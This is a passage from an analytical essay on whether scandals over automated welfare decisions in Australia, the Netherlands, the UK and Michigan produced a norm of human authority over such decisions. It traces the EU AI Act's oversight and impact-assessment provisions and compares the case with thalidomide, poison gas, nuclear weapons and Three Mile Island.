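| 3. General rules | Not yet; a promised framework, and separate rules for single programs |
| 4. Compliance when it is costly | No clear case; the aged care route has not started |
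| 5. Violators who feel bound to justify themselves | Yes, in aged care and disability insurance |
| 6. Sanctions | Partly; a defeat in the Senate and adverse findings, but no penalty for leaving a person out |

Australia scores higher than the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on the first sign because its later disputes have been about who has final authority over decisions. It scores lower than both on the third because an Australian's rights depend on which program made the decision, whereas Britain has a statutory right to human intervention and the Dutch regulator requires "meaningful" intervention in some cases.

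The fifth sign is also stronger in Australia. The health department defended its tool as fairer between people with similar needs, not just as quicker or cheaper, and took care to deny that it was AI. The government described the NDIS power as administrative, although the definition in its own bill was much wider. Finnemore and Sikkink look for explanations of this kind, but these required little sacrifice. The department gave something up only after the Senate had voted against it.

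The sixth sign requires a penalty even where the automated result was correct. The Ombudsman's aged care report comes close, because he found the administration of the system unreasonable without establishing that any particular classification was wrong. But his finding is not binding, and the override he recommended would apply only to results that are bad for the older person. If the tool had classified Joan correctly, her assessor would have had no reason to use the override.

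## Did the scandals change rules in other countries?

A norm cascades only when other governments adopt it, so what Australia, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom did at home cannot show that a norm has spread. Lawmakers abroad might cite a scandal in debate, propose a provision in its name, or pass a rule that would probably not exist without it. Only the last would show that the scandal had changed foreign law, and it is hard to prove why a rule was passed.

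Foreign citations of the scandals are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that the scandals changed any rules. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (Heikkilä, 2022), a Politico article, described the childcare benefits affair, and in 2025 somebody filed it as testimony with a committee of the Maryland legislature. The story had evidently reached American state lawmakers, but it may not have changed any votes.

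The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is a better test. It binds 27 countries, and the EU negotiated it from 2021 to 2024, while the Dutch affair was still in the news.

### How the Dutch affair reached Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned. That October, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) made demands of governments in general, including a binding human rights impact assessment for public-sector algorithms and an oversight body that could issue binding decisions.

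Amnesty also described a perverse effect of the GDPR, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. Parents whose applications the Dutch risk model rated as low-risk had this right, because the software approved those applications automatically. Parents whose applications received a high score lost it because an official reviewed their files, even though the official couldn't see the reasons for the score either.

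The Dutch politician Alexandra van Huffelen raised the affair in Brussels in a 2022 speech (*Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen, 30 maart 2022, Brussel*), asking for improvements to the draft act "with the Dutch childcare benefits case in mind". She had met ten victims a week when she was the minister responsible for redress. She wanted rights assessments covering a system's whole life, a legal right to complain, and a human decision wherever a system greatly affects people. According to Heikkilä, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's top digital official, had also described the affair as something every government should fear.

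Thirty-six members of the European Parliament put a formal question to the Commission about the Dutch childcare benefits affair in June 2022. The four points in the question, *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms* (Rafaela, Semedo and colleagues, 2022), concerned the breach of rights, racism and compensation, and none mentioned the AI Act.

The act did come up when Parliament debated the question that October. The European Parliament published the transcript under a Lithuanian title, *Nyderlandų vaikų priežiūros išmokų skandalas, institucinis rasizmas ir algoritmai* (2022). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who was helping to negotiate the act, wanted it to ensure that such an affair could never happen again, and asked for a human rights test, a strong right to an explanation and mandatory human oversight. Agnes Jongerius, a Dutch Social Democrat, suggested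 using the act to stop governments from processing dual nationality in algorithms. Helena Dalli, the commissioner for equality, spoke twice without mentioning the act.

The version of the Dutch benefits affair told in Brussels was simpler than the facts and better suited to a campaign for human authority over automated decisions. Van Huffelen listed a lack of human verification among the causes, although she also called AI an amplifier rather than the heart of the problem. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, told the European Parliament that an algorithm had decided to withdraw the benefits. In the Netherlands, the Tax Administration maintained that an official had checked every file, and the Dutch parliamentary report was mainly about harsh laws and deferential judges.

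### Human oversight was already in the draft

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret a result, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

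These provisions cover much of what a reviewer needs to override a decision in practice. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to make the decision. A benefits agency could comply by appointing an overseer who can intervene but seldom does.

Nearly all of Article 14, including the warning about automation bias, was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission had published ethics guidelines for AI that listed human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements. The Dutch affair had by then been national news for seven months, but the coverage was mostly about withheld allowances. The Dutch Data Protection Authority did not establish that the risk model used nationality until July 2020.

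The draft act already provided for mandatory human oversight when van Sparrentak asked for it in 2022, so the act's main provision on human authority would almost certainly exist without the Dutch affair.

### The impact assessment was not

The case for a Dutch origin is stronger for Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments, because the Commission's proposal contained no such duty. In a committee debate in June 2022, Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the act through Parliament, called the assessment "a crucial point that is missing" (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*). Parliament then proposed it as a new Article 29a, according to a 2023 legal opinion by AWO.

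The final version, Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. An honest assessment of the Dutch risk model would have had to consider its effect on parents without Dutch citizenship.

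There is good evidence that politicians proposed this duty as a response to the Dutch affair. In a March 2022 article about the lessons of the scandal, Heikkilä reported that van Sparrentak was pushing for it. A week later the Dutch parliament asked its government to make such assessments mandatory. According to *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, published by the civil society organization ECNL, the aim was to prevent abuses like those in the benefits affair. ECNL urged other EU countries to do the same.

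But the demand for human rights impact assessments came before the campaign. Amnesty International notes that the Council of Europe recommended them in April 2020. Amnesty asked the Commission for them that June, as did the campaign group EDRi.

Some form of impact assessment might well have entered the act without the benefits affair, since other cases also provided arguments. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a separate Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, supporters hailed this as the first ruling anywhere to halt a digital welfare system on human rights grounds. A Human Rights Watch report summarized in EDRi's *Artificial intelligence* (2021) used cases from six countries.

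The affair may have had more influence on who has to carry out the assessment. Renske Leijten, one of the Dutch politicians who exposed it, complained to Politico that the draft protected people better against companies than against governments, although a government had done the harm. Parliament wanted the duty to cover both. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), networks of equality and human rights bodies, were still asking negotiators that November to keep private companies in. The final text requires the assessment from public bodies but not from most private companies. This is consistent with the Dutch affair having influenced the negotiators, but companies may just have lobbied better.

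Parliament also added a right to an explanation, now Article 86. If a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role it played, even if an official made the final decision. This closes much of the gap that Amnesty had found in the GDPR. It fits the facts of the Dutch affair more closely than any other provision in the act.

Campaigners did not win some of the demands they tied most directly to the affair. Before the final negotiations in 2023, Amnesty International's *EU* cited the affair as a reason to ban profiling and risk assessment of people on welfare. Van Sparrentak wanted to ban fraud prediction based on profiling. The act prohibits using only someone's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime, but it does not generally prohibit scoring benefit claims for fraud. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had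 signed the 2022 question, told Thompson for *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* (2024) that Parliament could not have persuaded 27 governments to accept its whole position.

### Duties that do not apply yet

Articles 14 and 27 were due to apply to benefits systems from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027. The EU is still negotiating separate changes to the GDPR.

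Systems already in use by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring all of theirs into compliance by August 2, 2030. An agency that starts using a risk model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting either article. The 2030 deadline, more than nine years after the Dutch cabinet fell, was already in the original act. It is easy to misread as a general postponement for the public sector, as in the table of deadlines in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

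In the preamble to the amendments, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers explained that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected. They did not say they had changed their minds about oversight. Their explanation had some basis. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), had interviewed people who build and use high-risk systems and found that many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

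The amendments leave the text of Article 14 unchanged. They make Article 27 slightly easier to comply with, since agencies can now reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out. But Amnesty argued in 2021 that such assessments are poorly suited to this purpose, because they focus on how an agency handles data and not on the circumstances of the people affected.

The act would also almost certainly not cover the software in two of the three scandals, Robodebt's averaging formula and Horizon's bookkeeping. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its results, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. FRA wants the definition read broadly because simple systems can also harm people's rights. The act would probably cover the Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases, but not the all-or-nothing rule.

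### Rules that came before the scandals

The dates are a simple test of causation, since a scandal can't have caused a rule that was adopted before anyone knew about it.

| Rule | Date | What it required | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| French data protection law | January 1978 | No administrative decision that judges someone's behavior could rest solely on an automated profile | None of the three systems existed |
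| EU Data Protection Directive | October 1995 | A right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing | None of the three systems existed |
| GDPR | April 2016 | The same right, with revised exceptions and safeguards | Horizon's problems, to a limited extent |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In effect from April 2019 | An impact assessment, and a final decision by a person where the effects are most serious | Robodebt since December 2016; the Dutch affair since September 2018; the first major judgment against the Post Office |
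| Commission's proposal for the AI Act | April 2021 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | All three scandals |

The oldest of these rules is almost half a century old, so the idea that a computer should not make the final decision predates the scandals. Canada's directive is closer to the human-authority norm than the AI Act is, because it requires a person to make the final decision in the most serious cases. It also covers rule-based software, so it would have applied to a system like Robodebt in Canada. Robodebt had been public for more than two years when the directive was introduced, and officials in Ottawa may have had it in mind. The Dutch parliamentary report and the British television drama came later, so they could not have influenced the directive's introduction.

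The scandals could still have influenced how widely such rules apply, how quickly lawmakers act and how seriously authorities enforce them. The evidence is best for the first of these. Articles 27 and 86 of the EU's AI Act apply even when software only assists an official, unlike the GDPR's restrictions. But the law was already moving in that direction for other reasons. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in an ordinary German dispute over a refused loan, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

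Any urgency the affair created did not prevent the 2026 delay. There is also little sign of stronger enforcement abroad. Thompson reported in October 2024 that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and that these appeared to flag some groups disproportionately. No public authority elsewhere in the EU had investigated such a system as the Dutch had. If the affair had prompted other governments to examine their own software, that would have been stronger evidence of a spreading norm than speeches in Brussels.

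Public statements are also weak evidence of motive, because politicians look for vivid examples to support what they already want. The EU's institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act in private. EU governments had left the impact assessment out of their common position in December 2022, but accepted one a year later. Negotiating papers or interviews might show whether any government changed its mind because of the Dutch affair. For Robodebt and Horizon, comparable evidence would be a foreign bill whose sponsors named either scandal as the reason for a particular clause. It is unclear whether any such bill exists.

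### Michigan: a human-review rule that stayed local

Michigan had a similar failure before Robodebt became public. The state laid off staff at its unemployment agency and bought a $46 million fraud-detection system called MiDAS. In *Robogovt*, the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng (2025) writes that the software treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of fraud and automatically entered a finding against them.

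Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people as suspected fraudsters. Ng puts its error rate at 93 percent. The state took people's tax refunds and part of their wages, and charged them penalties of four times the amount they supposedly owed, plus interest. About 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy.

Lawsuits in Michigan achieved what most campaigners in the three scandals did not. In a 2017 settlement, the state agency agreed to stop using the system's automated functions without human review and to reverse and refund some of its fraud findings. In 2022, Michigan's supreme court ruled that people can sue state agencies for damages when the agencies violate their constitutional rights.

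The Michigan settlement's human-review rule clearly would not have existed without the scandal, because the settlement resolved a lawsuit over the harm. But it bound only the agency that signed it, and no other state or country had to decide whether it agreed with the rule. The state supreme court's ruling was broader, but it applied only in Michigan and concerned damages rather than who should make decisions. By the time the agency settled, Australia had put Robodebt into full operation with many of the same flaws.

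## Why some earlier catastrophes led to norms and others did not

Michigan's human-review rule did not spread beyond the state, but some disasters have changed what whole professions, or most governments, consider acceptable. Four twentieth-century cases show how much the results can vary: the drug thalidomide, gas in the First World War, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island.

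### Thalidomide: a bill that was already waiting

American drug law had changed after a disaster once before. In 1937 a company sold an anti-infective drug dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. It had tested the mixture for taste and color but not for safety, and the law did not require safety tests. John Swann, the historian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that reform bills had been stuck in Congress until people began to die. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

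In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices. A former company executive said some heavily advertised drugs did not work. By 1961 Kefauver had introduced a bill that would also tighten control over drug testing. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

In September 1960, an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days, so she returned the application as incomplete and asked for more data. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. In November 1961, the German pediatrician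 Widukind Lenz linked the drug to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist, described the birth defects caused by thalidomide to Congress in the spring of 1962, but Congress still did not act, and the press printed only a few short reports. In July, as his drug bill was losing momentum, Senator Estes Kefauver and his staff told the Washington Post how Frances Kelsey of the FDA had refused to approve thalidomide, and the story ran on the front page. The public then learned that the company had already supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. The FDA drafted extra provisions for the bill, both houses passed it unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it eight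 days later.

The policy window was open for about three months, which was long enough only because Kefauver had a bill ready. The remedy only partly matched the disaster, much as Birkland would expect. The law is best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but thalidomide was an effective sedative that harmed fetuses. The law's stricter supervision of trials and requirement for patients' informed consent addressed the disaster more directly.

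FDA approvals of new drugs fell under the new rules, from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 a year in the decade after it, Tantibanchachai reports. Critics blamed the law for higher prices and argued that patients should be free to take any safe drug they chose. The requirement survived anyway, and controlled trials became the professional standard.

Kelsey also had most of what the human reviewers at Centrelink lacked: the expertise to judge the evidence, the legal power to refuse, and managers who supported her when she did.

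### Gas: a prohibition older than the weapon

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed one. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban hardly mattered. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders on the Western Front, arguing that gas was no crueler than artillery, and its enemies soon used gas too.

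Two lobbies in the United States and Britain inadvertently helped to set gas apart from other weapons after the First World War, which might otherwise have made it an ordinary one. Chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure, so both exaggerated what future gas attacks would do. Opponents of gas told the same frightening stories, so the campaign for preparedness ended up building pressure for a ban.

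At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on any first use of gas, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons. Delegates accepted the ban partly because they believed they were only repeating old promises. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price and Tannenwald think governments would probably not have agreed to either ban without the 1899 Hague declaration on gas, which the First World War had seemed to discredit.

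The norm against chemical weapons has survived serious violations. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s but admitted this only in the last year of the war, when it said that it supported the general rule. After the gas attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied responsibility. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price argues that the denials and the outcry reinforced the taboo. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), Price adds that the attack provoked foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 other casualties had not.

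Italy's excuse shows that a norm can protect some people long before it protects others. The contrast between people in aged care and job seekers in Australia suggests the same.

### Hiroshima: seventeen years to a settled taboo

The atomic bombs of August 1945 did not shock most Americans into opposing nuclear weapons. About 86 percent of those surveyed soon afterward approved of the bombing, according to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005). The bombing seemed to continue a strategy of destroying cities from the air, which had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night of firebombing that March.

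People built the taboo on using nuclear weapons gradually. President Truman put the bombs under civilian control in 1946. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined a category of "weapons of mass destruction", which set nuclear weapons apart from ordinary explosives. In 1950 campaigners collected 500 million signatures, by Tannenwald's count, for a petition to ban the bomb. A communist-led organization had started the petition, which suited the Soviet Union but also appealed to people who had no interest in Soviet strategy. Fear of radiation spread during the 1950s.

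The American government resisted the taboo on using nuclear weapons. In 1956 its top military officer predicted that the whole world would come to accept their use. Institutions began to incorporate the taboo only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Tannenwald attributes the taboo to a grassroots movement, states without nuclear weapons, and Cold War rivalry.

The older norm against poison gas also helped establish the one against nuclear weapons. In June 1945, a group of atomic scientists suggested that public opinion might make the bomb as unusable as gas. After the war, American officials played down radiation sickness, apparently because they feared people would compare the bomb to gas.

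A rival explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is that leaders simply feared retaliation. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes a large body of research that tests this deterrence account against the moral one. Deterrence does not easily explain the first decade, when the United States had a near monopoly and still did not use the bomb in Korea. It probably explains more of the later non-use.

### Three Mile Island: attention without agreement

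In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio stopped a leak of cooling water before it became an accident. The same year, the engineer Carlyle Michelson wrote a report explaining how a misleading water level could fool operators during such a leak. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted on these warnings, according to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004).

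On March 28, 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania made the mistake that Michelson had described. Cooling water escaped, and part of the reactor core melted. For five days officials debated whether to evacuate and whether a hydrogen bubble might explode, though an explosion turned out to be impossible. Federal experts estimated that a person who stayed half a mile away would have received about 80 millirems of radiation, roughly a sixth of the annual limit. They expected the releases to cause less than one fatal cancer.

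Few accidents have attracted as much attention as Three Mile Island, but researchers disagree about what it changed. The publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) contrasts it with the Exxon Valdez oil spill, whose visible damage broke the deadlock in Congress. According to the summary, the effects of Three Mile Island were intangible, and it had "less concrete results" because people were already divided over nuclear power.

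Walker describes many concrete changes. A presidential commission made 44 recommendations, and White House staff and federal agencies fully endorsed 38. The NRC required more training on simulators, put more full-time inspectors at plants, and in August 1980 made a satisfactory emergency plan a condition of any new operating license. The utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Walker's and Birkland's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Birkland's contrast concerns national politics and most of Walker's examples come from the regulator and the industry. The essay *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* goes further than either, saying that the public successfully demanded legislation.

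Researchers also disagree about whether the accident stopped the growth of American nuclear power. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) points out that 40 percent of the country's reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) replies that utilities canceled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. It compares the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and estimates that, without the accident, the country could have had about 200 more reactors today. That estimate may also include the effects of other American problems at the time, such as high interest rates and weak demand for electricity.

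The investigators' main conclusion was that the industry had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people running it. The remedy was to give operators better training and instruments that showed them what was happening, so that they could use the authority they already had.

### Five conditions

Catastrophes lead to norms more easily when their causes are simple to explain. People could easily understand that thalidomide had stopped limbs from growing or that gas had choked soldiers. At Three Mile Island, a leak, a misleading instrument reading, poor training and an ignored report all contributed, and nobody could see the radiation. But a simple cause is not enough on its own. Everyone knew that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and most Americans still approved of its use.

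Governments responded faster when a remedy already existed. Congress had Kefauver's bill in 1962, and the diplomats in Washington had the 1899 declaration. In 1945 governments had no accepted rule for atomic weapons, and the categories and institutions took years to develop.

Advocates also have to stay organized after news coverage fades. Birkland found in his research on earthquakes and hurricanes that Congress had written the idea of limiting damage in advance into several laws, but that officials' behavior had apparently not changed. No social movement supported the idea, and when the Bush administration ended a promising program in 2001, few local supporters defended it. By contrast, the United Nations gave opponents of nuclear weapons a permanent forum, and INPO kept inspecting reactors long after news coverage of Three Mile Island had faded.

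For a norm to take hold, outsiders must be able to see when someone breaks it. Doctors can recognize the victims of a gas attack, and nobody can hide a nuclear strike on a city. Anyone can check whether a drug on sale has been approved.

Finally, opponents need to be able to tolerate the restrictions. Drug companies could still sell drugs, armies that gave up gas kept their explosives, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs. After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities accepted better training, but a halt to new construction permits would have threatened their business. A proposal for such a halt narrowly failed to win a majority on the presidential commission, and President Carter ruled out a lengthy moratorium.

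The table rates each country on these conditions as they apply to the norm of human authority, so a country with energetic campaigners can still score poorly if they wanted something else.

| Condition | Australia | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal story | Yes. A few lines of arithmetic show how averaging turned accurate records into a false debt. | No. A risk model, nationality data, suspicious officials and an all-or-nothing rule each did some of the harm. | Partly. Faulty accounts led to prosecutions, but the Post Office's concealment became just as large a part of the story. |
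| Remedy at hand | Partly. The department could have restored its old check with employers, but the Royal Commission proposed no general right to a human decision. | Partly. The GDPR already restricted solely automated decisions, but officials had formally handled the suspicious files. | Partly. Lawyers had proposed better disclosure of software faults, which would not require a person to decide anything. |
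| Organized advocates who outlast the news | Partly. Independent politicians and aged care groups took up human override in 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported. | Partly. Amnesty International and Dutch politicians campaigned for years, mainly for redress and against discrimination. | Partly. Bates's alliance has lasted since 2009, but it wanted the truth, compensation and cleared names. |
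| Breach that outsiders can see | Partly. Aged care assessors knew they had no override, but 19 of 23 agencies did not confirm on their websites whether they automated decisions. | No. The Tax Administration maintained that a person had checked every file before an allowance stopped. | No. Lawyers, magistrates and juries took part, which obscured how much depended on Horizon's figures. |
| Bearable cost for opponents | No. Robodebt's planned reviews were about 39 times the number that officers had handled each year. | Partly. Agencies may still let software select people for checks if a person then deals with each case. | Partly. For most automated decisions, an organization has to supply a person only when someone asks for one. |

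Australia has the clearest story and the highest cost. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom can bear the cost more easily, mainly because their rules require less.

### Savings and nominal review

An army that renounces poison gas loses something only when it would have liked to use it. A benefits agency that keeps people in charge of decisions pays their salaries every working day, and it gives up more by not automating as software becomes cheaper and more accurate. The savings from automation appear in the budget, but the false debts that a good reviewer prevents are not recorded anywhere.

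A rough calculation shows how tempting it is to make human review a formality. Suppose a proper investigation of a Robodebt file takes five hours and an officer works 1,600 hours a year. The 783,000 reviews that the Department of Human Services planned for 2016–17 would have needed about 2,450 officers. If officers spent two minutes on each file before clicking "approve", about 16 could have done all the reviews. In either case, the department could truthfully have told Parliament that a person had reviewed every debt.

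This makes the human-authority norm easy to evade. An agency under pressure can cut the time per case without changing the wording of its promise. It does not have to defy the norm openly, as Germany did with the norm against gas, or make excuses, as Iraq did. Outsiders see no breach, so nobody demands a justification, and campaigners have nothing to cite until the errors accumulate.

Nuclear power also had a case of nominal review. In 1987 it emerged that operators and supervisors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, who were formally in charge of the reactor, routinely slept on duty. Although there had been no accident, the NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the company's board into replacing its chief executive, as Walker recounts. This is close to the sixth sign of a norm, a real penalty for human inattention even though the machine had worked.

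Nuclear utilities had a selfish reason to be strict with one another, because the public would blame all of them for an accident at one plant. Benefits agencies have no such reason, since they lose nothing when another agency stops reading its files.

Drug regulation suggests that a norm can survive despite a large, permanent cost. But companies pay for most of the evidence, and the FDA saves no money by approving a drug quickly, whereas a benefits agency both makes the decision and records the savings. The 1962 law also changed the default by requiring the FDA to approve a drug before a company could sell it. Robodebt had the opposite default, because a recipient who did not respond incurred a debt. If the law made a debt unenforceable until a named officer had recorded the evidence for it, a missing review would at least be visible in the file. Officers could still complete the record without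 thinking, so someone would have to check samples of their work.

### How much four cases can prove

This comparison is biased toward successes because those are the cases people remember. Historians write about the Geneva Protocol because the norm lasted, while hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry remembers the leak at Davis-Besse. Michigan's unemployment scandal is also little known abroad. If many forgotten disasters also had simple stories and ready remedies, those conditions matter less than they seem to. A fairer test would start with a list of disasters compiled without knowing what followed. Birkland's 1997 book came closer to this by comparing whole classes of disaster, including ones that changed little.

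There are also more conditions than cases. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can show at most four of those combinations. Anyone who already knows how the cases ended can find conditions that fit. The poisonous medicine of 1937 provides a small check, because that disaster also got a stalled bill passed. But it happened in the same country and strengthened the same agency, so it is hardly independent evidence.

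The conditions also leave out luck. The gas lobby helped the campaign against gas by exaggerating the danger, which nobody planning the campaign would have relied on. If fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint with nuclear weapons, Hiroshima is weaker evidence of campaigners' influence than Tannenwald believes.

The lack of a settled norm by late 2026 is weak evidence that none will develop, because the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported only in 2023. Three years after Hiroshima, an observer could reasonably have concluded that no taboo against using nuclear weapons was forming, although one later did.

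Norms about weapons may be poor guides. They bind a limited number of governments, whose leaders rarely have to decide whether to use the weapons and do so under intense scrutiny. They also forbid an act, so a government can comply by doing nothing. The human-authority norm would bind thousands of offices making millions of decisions, and each office would have to keep doing tedious and expensive work. Drug approval and reactor safety are much closer comparisons. In both, a specialist regulator could refuse permission in advance. Data protection authorities can order an organization to stop using a system, but a benefits agency does not generally need their approval before it starts.
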